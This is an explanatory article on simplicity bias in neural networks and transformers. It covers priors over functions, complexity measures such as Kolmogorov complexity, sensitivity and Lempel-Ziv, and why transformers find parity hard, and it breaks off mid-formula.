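# Simplicity bias in large language models: where it comes from and whether it can be controlled

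## What simplicity bias is and how it is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple solution to a task when many other solutions fit the training data equally well. Researchers have reported it in image classifiers, in small networks that learn functions of bit strings, and in large language models. It matters because two models with identical results on their training data can behave quite differently on other inputs, and the data alone doesn't determine which one training will produce.

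Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks to answer a yes-or-no question about strings of seven bits. There are 128 such strings. If a network is trained on the right answers for 64 of them, 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) different functions fit its training data perfectly, because each of the other 64 strings could have either answer. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the unseen strings. The trained networks did far better than that when the target function was simple, but did poorly when it was very complex.

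Networks can also reach solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) cites older findings that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, and that researchers can deliberately "poison" a network so that it fits its training data but behaves randomly on held-out data.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, and simplicity bias is one kind. Some inductive bias is unavoidable. Under one of the "no free lunch" theorems, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen yes-or-no examples across all possible labelings of the data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that nearly all of those labelings are patternless noise, whereas real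 data sets have a great deal of structure. A bias toward simplicity therefore helps on most real problems.

A feature is a pattern in the input that helps to predict the output, and a spurious feature is one that predicts the output in the training data but not elsewhere. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses the standard example of a classifier that must separate water birds from land birds. Most of the water birds in the training photographs have water behind them. Checking for water is an easier rule than any based on beaks and feet, but it fails on a duck in a field.

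Almost every sentence of text has the same ambiguity. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists several features that each help a model predict the next word: a memorized phrase, a syntactic template, a stylistic cue, and the topic. Good predictions show only that the model has found some feature that works. The paper concludes that the model has found the easiest available one, which already assumes a simplicity bias.

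Simplicity bias is about the rule that leads from input to output, not a taste for short answers or plain wording. A model may need a very intricate rule to give a one-word answer, such as which side wins from a given chess position, while a trivial rule can fill a thousand pages. *BiasScope* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, defines a "simplification bias" as favoring simpler answers even where a more exact one is appropriate, and a "complexity bias" as the reverse. Both of these concern the text that a model approves or writes.

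### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute one function. Many settings can produce the same function, so we can ask how much of the space of possible weights each function takes up.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply:

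θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient ∇L from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is much cheaper than using all of them. SGD is the plainest optimizer, that is, the plainest rule for turning gradients into weight updates.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers (a vector) that also encodes its position. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For every position, a head scores each position it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the vectors at those positions in those proportions. A small neural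 network then processes the vector at each position separately.

Transformers also apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by the entries' standard deviation. When the entries are nearly equal, this division can greatly magnify the small differences between them. Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute part of transformers' difficulty with certain functions to this magnification in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

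Language models get most of their training during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token in large amounts of text. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next. Some models, such as BERT, learn to fill in masked tokens instead. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. During in-context learning, the model infers the task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and its weights don't change.

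### Three claims under one name

The phrase "simplicity bias" covers three different claims about such systems, and papers do not always say which one they mean.

One claim is that a network can be biased toward simple functions before any training. When the weights are drawn at random, the network computes a given function f with probability P(f), and this distribution is called the prior over functions. If simple functions have a disproportionate share of the probability, then the architecture and the way of drawing the weights together already favor simple functions.

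Another claim is that gradient descent often learns simple solutions first and more complex ones later. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) call this dynamical simplicity bias in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They link it to saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss.

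The remaining claim is about how a trained model uses the examples in its prompt. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave transformers examples that both a simpler and a richer class of hypotheses could explain. They used linear regression and Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Any chain that depends on one earlier symbol can also be described as a chain that depends on two, so data from the simpler chain never rule out the more complex class. The transformers' predictions consistently matched the simplest hypothesis that explained the examples, and GPT-4 showed a similar bias on small logical functions.

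Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested untrained and trained networks separately in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They drew random weights for transformers and for LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Then they trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels and repeated the measurement after every pass through the data. The functions grew more complex during training. This is a clear case of networks learning simple functions first, but training did not end with a simple function, because no simple function fits random labels.

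A result about the prior also does not always predict what happens in training. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialized transformers lean toward functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit changes. Taken at face value, the theory implies that transformers should be unable to learn to copy the first bit of a long string. In the paper's experiments they learned this easily at practical lengths, although the general leaning survived training. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite some evidence of a closer link between the prior and training. Earlier work found, across a range of architectures and data sets, that SGD ends on a given function about as often as random sampling of weights would, if one kept only the samples that fit the training data. But this is an experimental finding about particular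 networks, and the prior can be used to draw conclusions about a trained model only if the finding holds for that network.

Zhang and colleagues find that the staged, simple-first learning they describe generally disappears if training starts from large random weights. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model's preference among hypotheses in context must come from the weights that training produced. That preference could be strong or weak regardless of the order in which the model learned things.

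### Ways to measure simplicity

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces an object x. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* gives the example of a 21-character instruction that prints "01" 500 times, producing 1,000 digits. Most strings can't be compressed this much. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound showing that at most one bit string in 1,024 has a program 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself.

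The measure has two well-known drawbacks. No algorithm can compute K in general, because some shorter programs never halt, which makes it impossible to check them all. K also depends on the chosen language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can determine which short strings count as simple, because a language can have a built-in command for any particular string.

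Researchers therefore use compression to measure complexity. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which belongs to the family of methods behind zip files, is computed by reading a string from left to right and cutting it into phrases. Each phrase ends as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier, so a repetitive string has few phrases. To apply this to a function of n bits, Mingard and colleagues list all 2^n inputs in a fixed order and measure the string formed by the outputs. The method misses any regularity that is not repetition, so it assigns high complexity to the digits of π even though a short program can print them.

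Sensitivity takes a different approach and asks how easily the output changes. For a yes-or-no function f and an input x of n bits, let s(f, x) be the number of positions at which flipping a single bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs:

as(f) = (1/2^n) Σ s(f, x)

Sensitivity runs from 0, for a function that ignores its input, to n, the number of input bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide it by n, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. For a function picked at random from all possible functions, this probability is near one half. Estimating sensitivity from a sample of inputs takes little compute, which explains much of its popularity.

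Average sensitivity can also be applied to text, though only roughly. For sentiment classifiers, Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced each word of a review with a random word, ten times per word, and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that the theory behind average sensitivity extends poorly from bits to the real-valued functions that networks compute, and that it fits the behavior of language models badly. In those models, the first and last tokens consistently have more influence than the rest, a difference that an average over positions hides.

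A measure closer to language is the order of interaction between tokens, which is the number of tokens a pattern involves jointly. "New" makes "York" more likely, which is an interaction of two tokens. Whether a review goes on to "recommend" or "avoid" a film may depend on the combination of "not" and "good" rather than on either word alone, which is an interaction of three. To measure this, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built artificial copies of a text collection that preserve interactions only up to a chosen order, and tested a transformer on each copy at successive points in its training on the real text.

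Zhang and colleagues instead call a solution simple if the architecture could express it with few effective units, whatever the actual size of the network. The unit depends on the architecture. In a self-attention model, it is the attention head. In a network of ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), the count shows up as the number of kinks in the function. In a purely linear network, the count is the rank, the number of independent directions in the input that affect the output. The same function may therefore be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

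Description length, finally, puts the model and the data on one scale. Suppose someone must transmit the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible. They can first send a model p, at a cost of L(p) bits, and then the labels given the model's predictions, at −log₂ p(y|x) bits each, so that confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. On average, as Marty and colleagues derive, the best choice is the model that minimizes

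L(p) + N · D(p)

where D(p) is the number of bits per example wasted because p differs from the true probabilities. Take two invented models. A crude one costs 20 bits and wastes half a bit per example, and a refined one costs 120 bits and wastes a tenth. The crude model wins up to 250 examples and the refined one after that. "The simplest adequate solution" therefore changes with the amount of data, which none of the other measures captures. The cost L(p) depends on what the learner has built in, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, and Marty and colleagues have to approximate it.

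### Three functions of three bits

Three functions of a three-bit input show how far the measures can diverge. The first copies the first bit, the second returns the majority bit, and the third returns the parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

| Function | Outputs for 000, 001, 010, … 111 | Average sensitivity | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 00001111 | 1 | x₁ |
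| Majority | 00010111 | 1.5 | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) |
| Parity | 01101001 | 3 | x₁x₂x₃ |

For the copying function, only flipping the first bit changes the output, so every input has sensitivity 1. For parity, flipping any bit changes the output, so every input has sensitivity 3. For majority, the inputs 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 because no single flip changes the output. In each of the other six inputs, two bits match, and flipping either of them changes the output, so the sensitivity is 2. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

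The formulas in the last column use +1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. They show how sensitivity relates to interaction order, since a product of three variables is a pattern that involves all three bits and doesn't appear in any pair of them. Copying has only a one-variable term, and parity has only the three-variable term. Majority has four terms with coefficients of one half (up to sign), and the average number of variables in them, (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4, is again 1.5.

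On three bits, majority and a randomly chosen function both have an average sensitivity of 1.5, so majority doesn't look simpler by this measure. It does on longer inputs, because, as Hahn and Rofin note, the average sensitivity of majority grows only like √n. For 101 bits it is about 8, compared with about 50 for a random function. Parity on 101 bits has a sensitivity of 101, the maximum possible.

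Yet a very short program can compute parity. It starts with 0, reads the bits one by one, and switches between 0 and 1 whenever it reads a one. The same program works for any number of bits. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity also has simple representations in several formal languages that theorists have proposed as models of what transformers can compute. So parity is very simple by Kolmogorov complexity, even though it is about as complex as a function can be by sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but functions with low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity.

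When complexity is measured by compression, the result depends on the string's length. With eight outputs, a standard version of the Lempel-Ziv procedure cuts the copying string into three phrases, the majority string into four and the parity string into five, the same ranking as sensitivity. On longer inputs the parity string is highly repetitive, and the number of phrases grows roughly in step with n while the string doubles in length with each added bit. Parity becomes complex again in a more restricted language. Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured functions by the smallest expression that joins "and" clauses with "or". Majority needs three clauses of two variables each, while parity needs four clauses of three variables, and 2^(n−1) clauses in general, because such expressions have no loops.

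The choice of measure matters for parity in particular because transformers have difficulty learning it, while older recurrent networks learn it easily. The transformers' difficulty is an example of simplicity bias if we measure simplicity by sensitivity, but an exception to it if we measure by program length.

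## The bias built into a network before training

A network with random weights already computes some function, which may be simple or complex. To find out which, researchers draw all the weights at random, feed the network every possible input, and record the outputs. They repeat this many times to estimate P(f), the prior over functions.

Suppose a single neuron has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + c is above zero and 0 otherwise. Let the weight w and the offset c each take one of eight values: −3.5, −2.5 and so on up to 3.5. That makes 64 settings but only four possible functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse it. The two constant functions have 48 of the settings, compared with 32 if all four functions had equal shares, largely because the offset alone decides the output whenever it is larger in size than the weight.

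*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports the same kind of count for a neuron with seven inputs. Seven weights and an offset, at eight values each, allow 2^24 settings (about 17 million), few enough for a computer to go through them all. In ordinary networks the weights vary continuously, so a function's share is a volume rather than a count. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), define it as

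P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where N(θ) is the function that the network computes with weights θ, and p(θ) is the distribution of the random weights. The bracketed term is 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the probability that a random draw of weights lands on f.

### A ceiling on complex functions

For many maps of this kind, P(f) stays under a ceiling that falls exponentially as complexity rises:

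P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, usually from Lempel-Ziv compression of its list of outputs. The positive constant a sets how steeply the ceiling falls with each extra bit, and b moves the whole ceiling up or down. Both depend on the architecture and the distribution of weights, but not on the function. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* notes that a little sampling is enough to fit them, and that they can often be derived from theory without sampling.

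With a = 1, a function that is 20 bits simpler than another has an upper bound on its probability that is 2^20 times higher, so it can be about a million times more likely. With a = 1/2, the same 20-bit difference raises the bound by a factor of about a thousand.

The reasoning behind the bound comes from algorithmic information theory. If someone fed random bits to a general-purpose computer, the probability of entering a particular program of K bits would be 2^−K, so outputs with short programs would appear often. A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and only a weaker version of the argument applies to it, but that version also applies to many other systems. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities* lists protein structures, RNA, differential equations and models of financial time series among the systems that show the same pattern, so a bias toward simple outputs does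 not depend on anything specific to neural networks.

The formula is only an upper bound on a function's probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare but allows simple ones to be rare too. A function with a very short program can still have a probability far below the bound if it is hard to express in the architecture.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied this idea to deep learning in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They studied ReLU networks that compute yes-or-no functions of bit strings. According to Mingard and colleagues' summary, P(f) fell exponentially with complexity for several ways of drawing the random weights. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that this bias could explain why networks generalize, if real data are simple in the same sense.

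Nobody could change the prior of these networks by much, so that argument left open the possibility that the bias toward simplicity merely accompanied whatever property made them generalize.

### Weakening the prior

Mingard and colleagues closed part of the gap by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σw. When σw is small, each layer shrinks the differences between inputs, which physicists call the ordered regime. When σw is large, the differences grow from layer to layer until two similar inputs can give unrelated outputs. The prior favors simple functions less in this chaotic regime, so changing σw adjusts the strength of the bias, though it has almost no effect in ReLU networks.

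The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and were given the seven-bit task from the previous section. The team estimated the prior from 100 million random draws of the weights, at settings from σw = 1, where it resembles the prior of ReLU networks, up to σw = 8. They then trained networks at both ends of this range, starting from 1,000 sets of random weights. On simple targets, the σw = 8 networks made far more errors on the unseen strings than the σw = 1 networks, and the gap shrank as the target became more complex. The most common solution at σw = 1 was usually simpler than the target function, while the solutions at σw = 8 were usually more complex.

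This is surprising because the prior at σw = 8 still strongly favors simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, yet this preference was too weak to produce good generalization.

The explanation is that complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so the number doubles with each extra bit. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit (a = 1), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If a is 0.9 instead, a level 100 bits more complex than another has 2^100 times as many functions, each 2^90 times less likely, so the network is about a thousand times more likely to land on the more complex level. Measured this way, the prior at σw = 1 is nearly flat across levels of complexity, while the prior at σw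 = 8 gives far more probability to complex functions than to simple ones.

Another experiment discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. All the learners did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that, a learner that picked at random among functions that fit the data made steadily more errors. The σw = 1 network's error hardly changed, because it seldom found the complex solutions that the higher limit allowed.

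### Predicting where training ends

Changing σw also changes training, since gradients behave differently in a chaotic network. Gradient descent might therefore have caused the poor results at σw = 8. Mingard and colleagues tested this with a calculation that doesn't use gradient descent.

Imagine drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that classify the whole training set S correctly. Bayes' rule gives the probability of ending with a function f that fits the data:

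P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that don't fit have probability zero. Among the functions that do, the relative probabilities are exactly those of the prior.

Larger training sets rule out more functions. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it fits about one in 850 random training sets of 64 examples. For each level of complexity, the team took the five functions with the fewest errors, averaged their probabilities of fitting the training set, and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. This gave a predicted distribution over the complexity of the final solution.

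They compared the prediction with the results of a variant of SGD over 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training sets. The prediction reproduced the main features of the results at both settings of σw, for several targets and training set sizes. Using one function or fifty per level instead of five made little difference. Because the calculation doesn't use gradient descent, its success at σw = 8 is good evidence that the weaker prior caused most of the damage. The test is coarse because the calculation predicts how complex the final function will be, and two functions of equal complexity can give quite different answers.

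Mingard and colleagues found similar trends with images. They trained networks with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new images fell as σw or the number of layers rose. For the digits, they also estimated the prior, using a measure of how densely the boundaries between classes run through the data, and found that larger weights again shifted it toward complex functions. The systems were too large for them to calculate the Bayesian prediction, so the case for images rests on the resemblance to the seven-bit problem.

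### A machine with an exact solution

All of these priors are estimates from samples. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) derives one exactly for a simpler system. The machine has k true-or-false inputs, followed by a stack of layers with k nodes each. Each node computes a function of all k nodes in the layer below, chosen at random with every possible function equally likely. A single node at the top gives the output.

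With two inputs, there are 16 possible functions. A single random node computes each with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. Adding one layer of two nodes beneath it creates 16^3, or 4,096, ways to fill in the machine, and the probabilities are no longer equal:

| Function of two inputs | Ones in its list of four outputs | Probability of each such function |
|---|---|---|
| Always false, always true | 0 or 4 | 16.6% |
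| "And", "or" and their variants | 1 or 3 | 5.3% |
| Copy or reverse one input, "exactly one is true" and its opposite | 2 | 4.1% |

To see why, suppose we add the new layer at the bottom of the existing machine, which outputs 1 for w of its 2^k possible inputs. The new layer replaces each input with one of those 2^k inputs chosen at random, so each entry in the new list of outputs is 1 with probability w/2^k. As layers accumulate, the number of ones drifts at random. Once the list is all zeros or all ones, it can never change.

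Among non-constant functions, this drift makes every number of ones in the outputs about equally likely. Very few functions have almost all their outputs the same, so each of those receives a large share of the probability. With three inputs, for example, 8 functions have a single one among their eight outputs and 70 have four. If both groups were equally likely, a function in the smaller group would be almost nine times as likely as one in the larger. Fink shows that probability comes to fall exponentially with information content, which he defines as the number of bits needed to state how many ones a function outputs and then identify it among all functions with that many. He checked the formula by testing every possible machine for two inputs and up to four added layers, and by sampling two million machines at a time for larger cases.

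As the machine gets deeper, the probabilities of "always true" and "always false" each approach one half, and the probabilities of all other functions approach zero. In a follow-up, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, Fink (2026) finds that the bias among these other functions first peaks at a depth proportional to 2^k, where k is the number of inputs. Each additional input therefore doubles the depth at which the machine is most useful as a source of simple but non-constant functions. Fink also cites earlier work in which random ReLU networks computed only constant functions of bit strings in the limit of infinite depth.

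The proof covers a narrower kind of simplicity than its title suggests. A function's probability depends only on how many ones it outputs across all inputs, so copying the first input is exactly as likely as parity or a patternless function that is true half the time. Copying is far simpler than the patternless function by Lempel-Ziv complexity or sensitivity. In a summary of the result, Fink states that depth drives the outputs toward "algorithmic probability", the 2^−K rule for random programs. That holds for functions that are mostly true or mostly false, but fails for balanced functions with a short description. The machine's nodes are also equally likely to compute any function, whereas a neuron with random weights strongly favors some functions over others.

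### Untrained language models

Listing every input to a language model is impossible. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^14 possible three-token prompts. Researchers have instead let untrained models generate sequences and measured how complex the sequences are. This test is less direct, because a model can produce a repetitive sequence from one prompt and still compute a complicated function across all prompts.

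Goldblum and colleagues generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols from GPT-2 models with random weights, drawing new weights for each sequence. Only 1,024 different sequences are possible, so each appeared often enough for a reliable count. The researchers defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. A run of ten zeros has complexity 1, and alternating zeros and ones have complexity 2. The untrained models produced simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones. They also predicted the next symbol better than chance when the sequence was simple.

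A second test with longer sequences shows how small the effect can be. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each model, and as many from a uniform random source. The average complexities were:

| Source of the sequences | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Uniform random source | 98.36 | – |

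The untrained models' average differs from pure chance by less than 0.4 on a scale of 100. With so many samples, the difference is far too large to be luck, and the paper correctly concludes that even randomly initialized models prefer simple sequences. But pretraining lowered the average by more than a hundred times as much. The untrained models would have the same average if about one sequence in 270 repeated a single symbol throughout and all the others were random.

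This is partly due to the measure. No block shorter than the whole sequence can produce 99 zeros followed by a single one, so that sequence scores 100, which is higher than the average for random noise. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity would be lower because the sequence is regular.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of the architecture produce the bias. They began with small networks that turn two input numbers into one output number. Evaluating such a network over a grid of inputs gives a grayscale picture of the function, which looks smooth if the function is simple and grainy if it is complex. They assessed complexity using the Lempel-Ziv measure, the average frequency of the waves that make up each picture, and the average order of the polynomials needed to describe it. The three measures agreed closely.

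The results depended on the network's components, including the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Lower | Larger weights mostly rescale the output without changing its shape |
| Residual connections | Lower | The input can bypass the stacked activations |
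| Layer normalization | Lower | It cancels the effect of larger weights |
| More neurons per layer | None | Their contributions average out |
| More layers | Higher, except with ReLU | Each layer bends the function again |
| Multiplying internal signals together | Higher | Products create finer variation |

Greater depth thus made many of these networks more complex, whereas it makes Fink's machine simpler, probably because the machine loses information at each layer. Once two inputs produce the same combination of trues and falses, no later layer can separate them. Layers of real numbers rarely merge two inputs exactly, and with tanh and large weights they push similar inputs apart.

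Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like television static. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it didn't generalize, so it was useless in practice. Simplicity bias therefore depends on a network's design, and the designs that became popular happen to have it.

A transformer has components of both kinds. Attention multiplies internal signals, which should raise complexity, while layer normalization, residual connections and the GELU activation (a smoothed version of ReLU) should lower it. To measure their combined effect, the team generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained GPT-2 models. Each model had new random weights and received a single random token as its prompt, and at each step it output the token with the highest probability.

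The standard GPT-2 design produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or a sine function made them more complex. Increasing the scale of the signals after layer normalization also raised complexity, and adding layers magnified the differences between designs. These results mostly matched those from the small networks, although Teney and colleagues could not explain some bumps in the curves for three activation functions.

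Always choosing the most likely token probably exaggerates the simplicity of all these sequences, since no random draw interrupts a repetition. Every design used the same procedure, so the differences between designs are more informative than the overall level of simplicity. They show that components of a transformer shift the bias before training.

### Whether training adds to the prior

Two lines of work support something close to the view that the prior alone can predict the outcome of training. On this view, the optimizer only has to find weights that fit the data.

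The first compares training with random sampling function by function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) found that SGD reaches a given function about as often as random sampling of weights would. The later seven-bit study found the same agreement on its own problem. The title says "almost" because the agreement is approximate, and choices such as the step size still cause smaller deviations.

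The second line of work removes the gradients. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues found networks that fit the training data without using gradient descent, including by drawing random weights until a set happened to fit. Teney and colleagues report that these networks generalized well, so gradient descent cannot be necessary for good generalization. But they dispute the paper's title, because the results held when they changed the loss function and failed when they substituted their network without a frequency preference. They argue that random sampling finds good solutions because almost every setting of the weights in a standard architecture computes a simple function.

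Teney and colleagues also tested the effect of the architecture separately from that of the starting point. Earlier work had found that networks that start with complex functions also learn complex functions more easily, and had concluded that the starting function causes the difference. Teney and colleagues took an architecture that favors simplicity and began training from rare starting weights that produce a complex function. The trained networks did not end with complex solutions. The architecture evidently influences which solutions gradient descent can easily reach, as well as the function the network starts with.

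*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) challenges the idea that the prior is enough to explain generalization. Peleg and Hein compared networks trained by SGD with randomly sampled networks, keeping only those that fit a small training set perfectly, and varied the width and depth. Wider networks generalized better when they were trained by SGD but not when they were randomly sampled, so the improvement came from SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse by about the same amount under both methods, so that effect came from the architecture.

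This finding fits well with *Neural Redshift*, where adding neurons to a layer did not change the complexity of random networks. If the prior doesn't change with width, it cannot explain why width helps. The same finding is harder to reconcile with the strong reading of *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, that the optimizer contributes nothing important.

Mingard and colleagues leave room for both results by separating two questions. They study why networks with far more weights than training examples generalize at all. They expect the optimizer to matter for the other question, which is why one network that generalizes does so better than another. They point out that SGD probably lets a network learn its own useful features, which the prior over functions doesn't account for. On the evidence so far, this division is fair for small classification problems. It doesn't much help anyone who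 wants to predict a language model from its prior, because the interesting differences between language models are mostly in how well they generalize, not whether they do. Increasing width is also one of the main ways these models have grown.

### From small networks to billions of weights

Evidence quickly becomes scarce as models get larger. Direct estimates of P(f) exist for strings of seven bits. Goldblum and colleagues tested untrained language models up to GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion weights, but they measured the complexity of its output rather than its prior over functions. Sampling random networks until one fits the data is infeasible at this scale, because no realistic number of draws would produce a model that predicts English.

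Goldblum and colleagues tested much larger models that had already been trained. They built number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to the first 30 digits of each sequence. This probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and the largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probability than a much smaller version did. But these models had been trained on enormous amounts of text, which includes many simple number sequences, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the preference existed before training.

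Applying the Bayesian argument to language also raises a problem. In the seven-bit experiments, a function either fits the training data or it doesn't, and the prior determines the relative probability of those that fit. A language model never fits its text perfectly, because several words could follow almost any passage. Candidate functions therefore differ in how well they predict the text, and these differences add up over its whole length.

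If one function is 20 bits simpler than another, it could be about a million times more likely under the prior with a = 1. Over a trillion tokens of text, the more complex function cancels that advantage if it encodes the text in 20 fewer bits, or 0.00000000002 fewer bits per token. So if training behaved like Bayesian sampling, the text would outweigh the prior wherever the two functions made even slightly different predictions about it. The prior would still matter for behavior that the text doesn't determine, such as responses to prompts unlike anything in the training data.

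Researchers do not know whether the training of large models behaves like Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer introduces, and that the bias at initialization may also play an important part. Their own experiments did not go beyond small image classifiers.

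## Why transformers find sensitive functions hard

One reason transformers favor low-sensitivity functions is specific to attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average over all n positions in the input. Each position's weight is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all positions. If every score lies between −1 and 1, no weight can exceed e²/n, or about 7.4/n. In a string of 1,000 tokens, each weight is at most 0.74%, so changing one token hardly changes the average.

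Hahn and Rofin start from an earlier theorem that extends this to a whole transformer. Without layer normalization, changing one input bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on the size of the weights.

Parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, is awkward for a transformer to compute. An attention head that attends equally to every position computes the proportion of ones. For 100 bits, strings with 50 and 51 ones give 0.50 and 0.51, and the rest of the network has to turn that difference of 0.01 into opposite answers, then reverse the answer again at 0.52, and so on along the whole range.

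Taken alone, the theorem implies that copying the first bit should also be hard, yet transformers learn this easily. They can do so by giving the first position an attention score that exceeds each of the others by log n, so that it receives about half of the total weight at any input length n. This works for functions that depend on only a few positions, but not for parity, which depends on every position, so the network must amplify many small differences instead.

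### The cost of amplification

Layer normalization, which magnifies small differences between nearly equal entries of a vector, can provide the amplification. Its multiplying factor is 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Hahn and Rofin take the largest factor in each layer, multiply these together, and call the product the "blowup". They prove that

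C · E[Blowup²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

where as(f) is the average sensitivity of the function, H is the number of attention heads, E is the average over all strings, and C is a quantity that rises steeply with the size of the weights. A transformer that computes a sensitive function therefore needs large weights, a large blowup, or both.

For parity, as(f) = n, and the first term on the right is about 5 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000. For majority, as(f) grows only like √n, so the term shrinks as strings get longer. For copying the first bit, it shrinks even faster. Majority requires a large blowup on strings with almost equal numbers of zeros and ones, but these make up a smaller share of all strings as length increases.

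Hahn and Rofin checked the trade-off between weight size and blowup by training transformers on parity with different learning rates and penalties on large weights. Models with smaller weights had a larger blowup, and longer strings required more of the two combined. For the less sensitive functions, string length made no visible difference.

### Solutions that break easily

Weights that compute parity do exist. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed such a transformer by hand in 2022, and found that a small change to one of its parameters greatly increased the loss. Hahn and Rofin show that every transformer for a highly sensitive function has this weakness. They measure it by adding a random change Δ of fixed size ρ to the weights θ:

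Sharpness = E (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²

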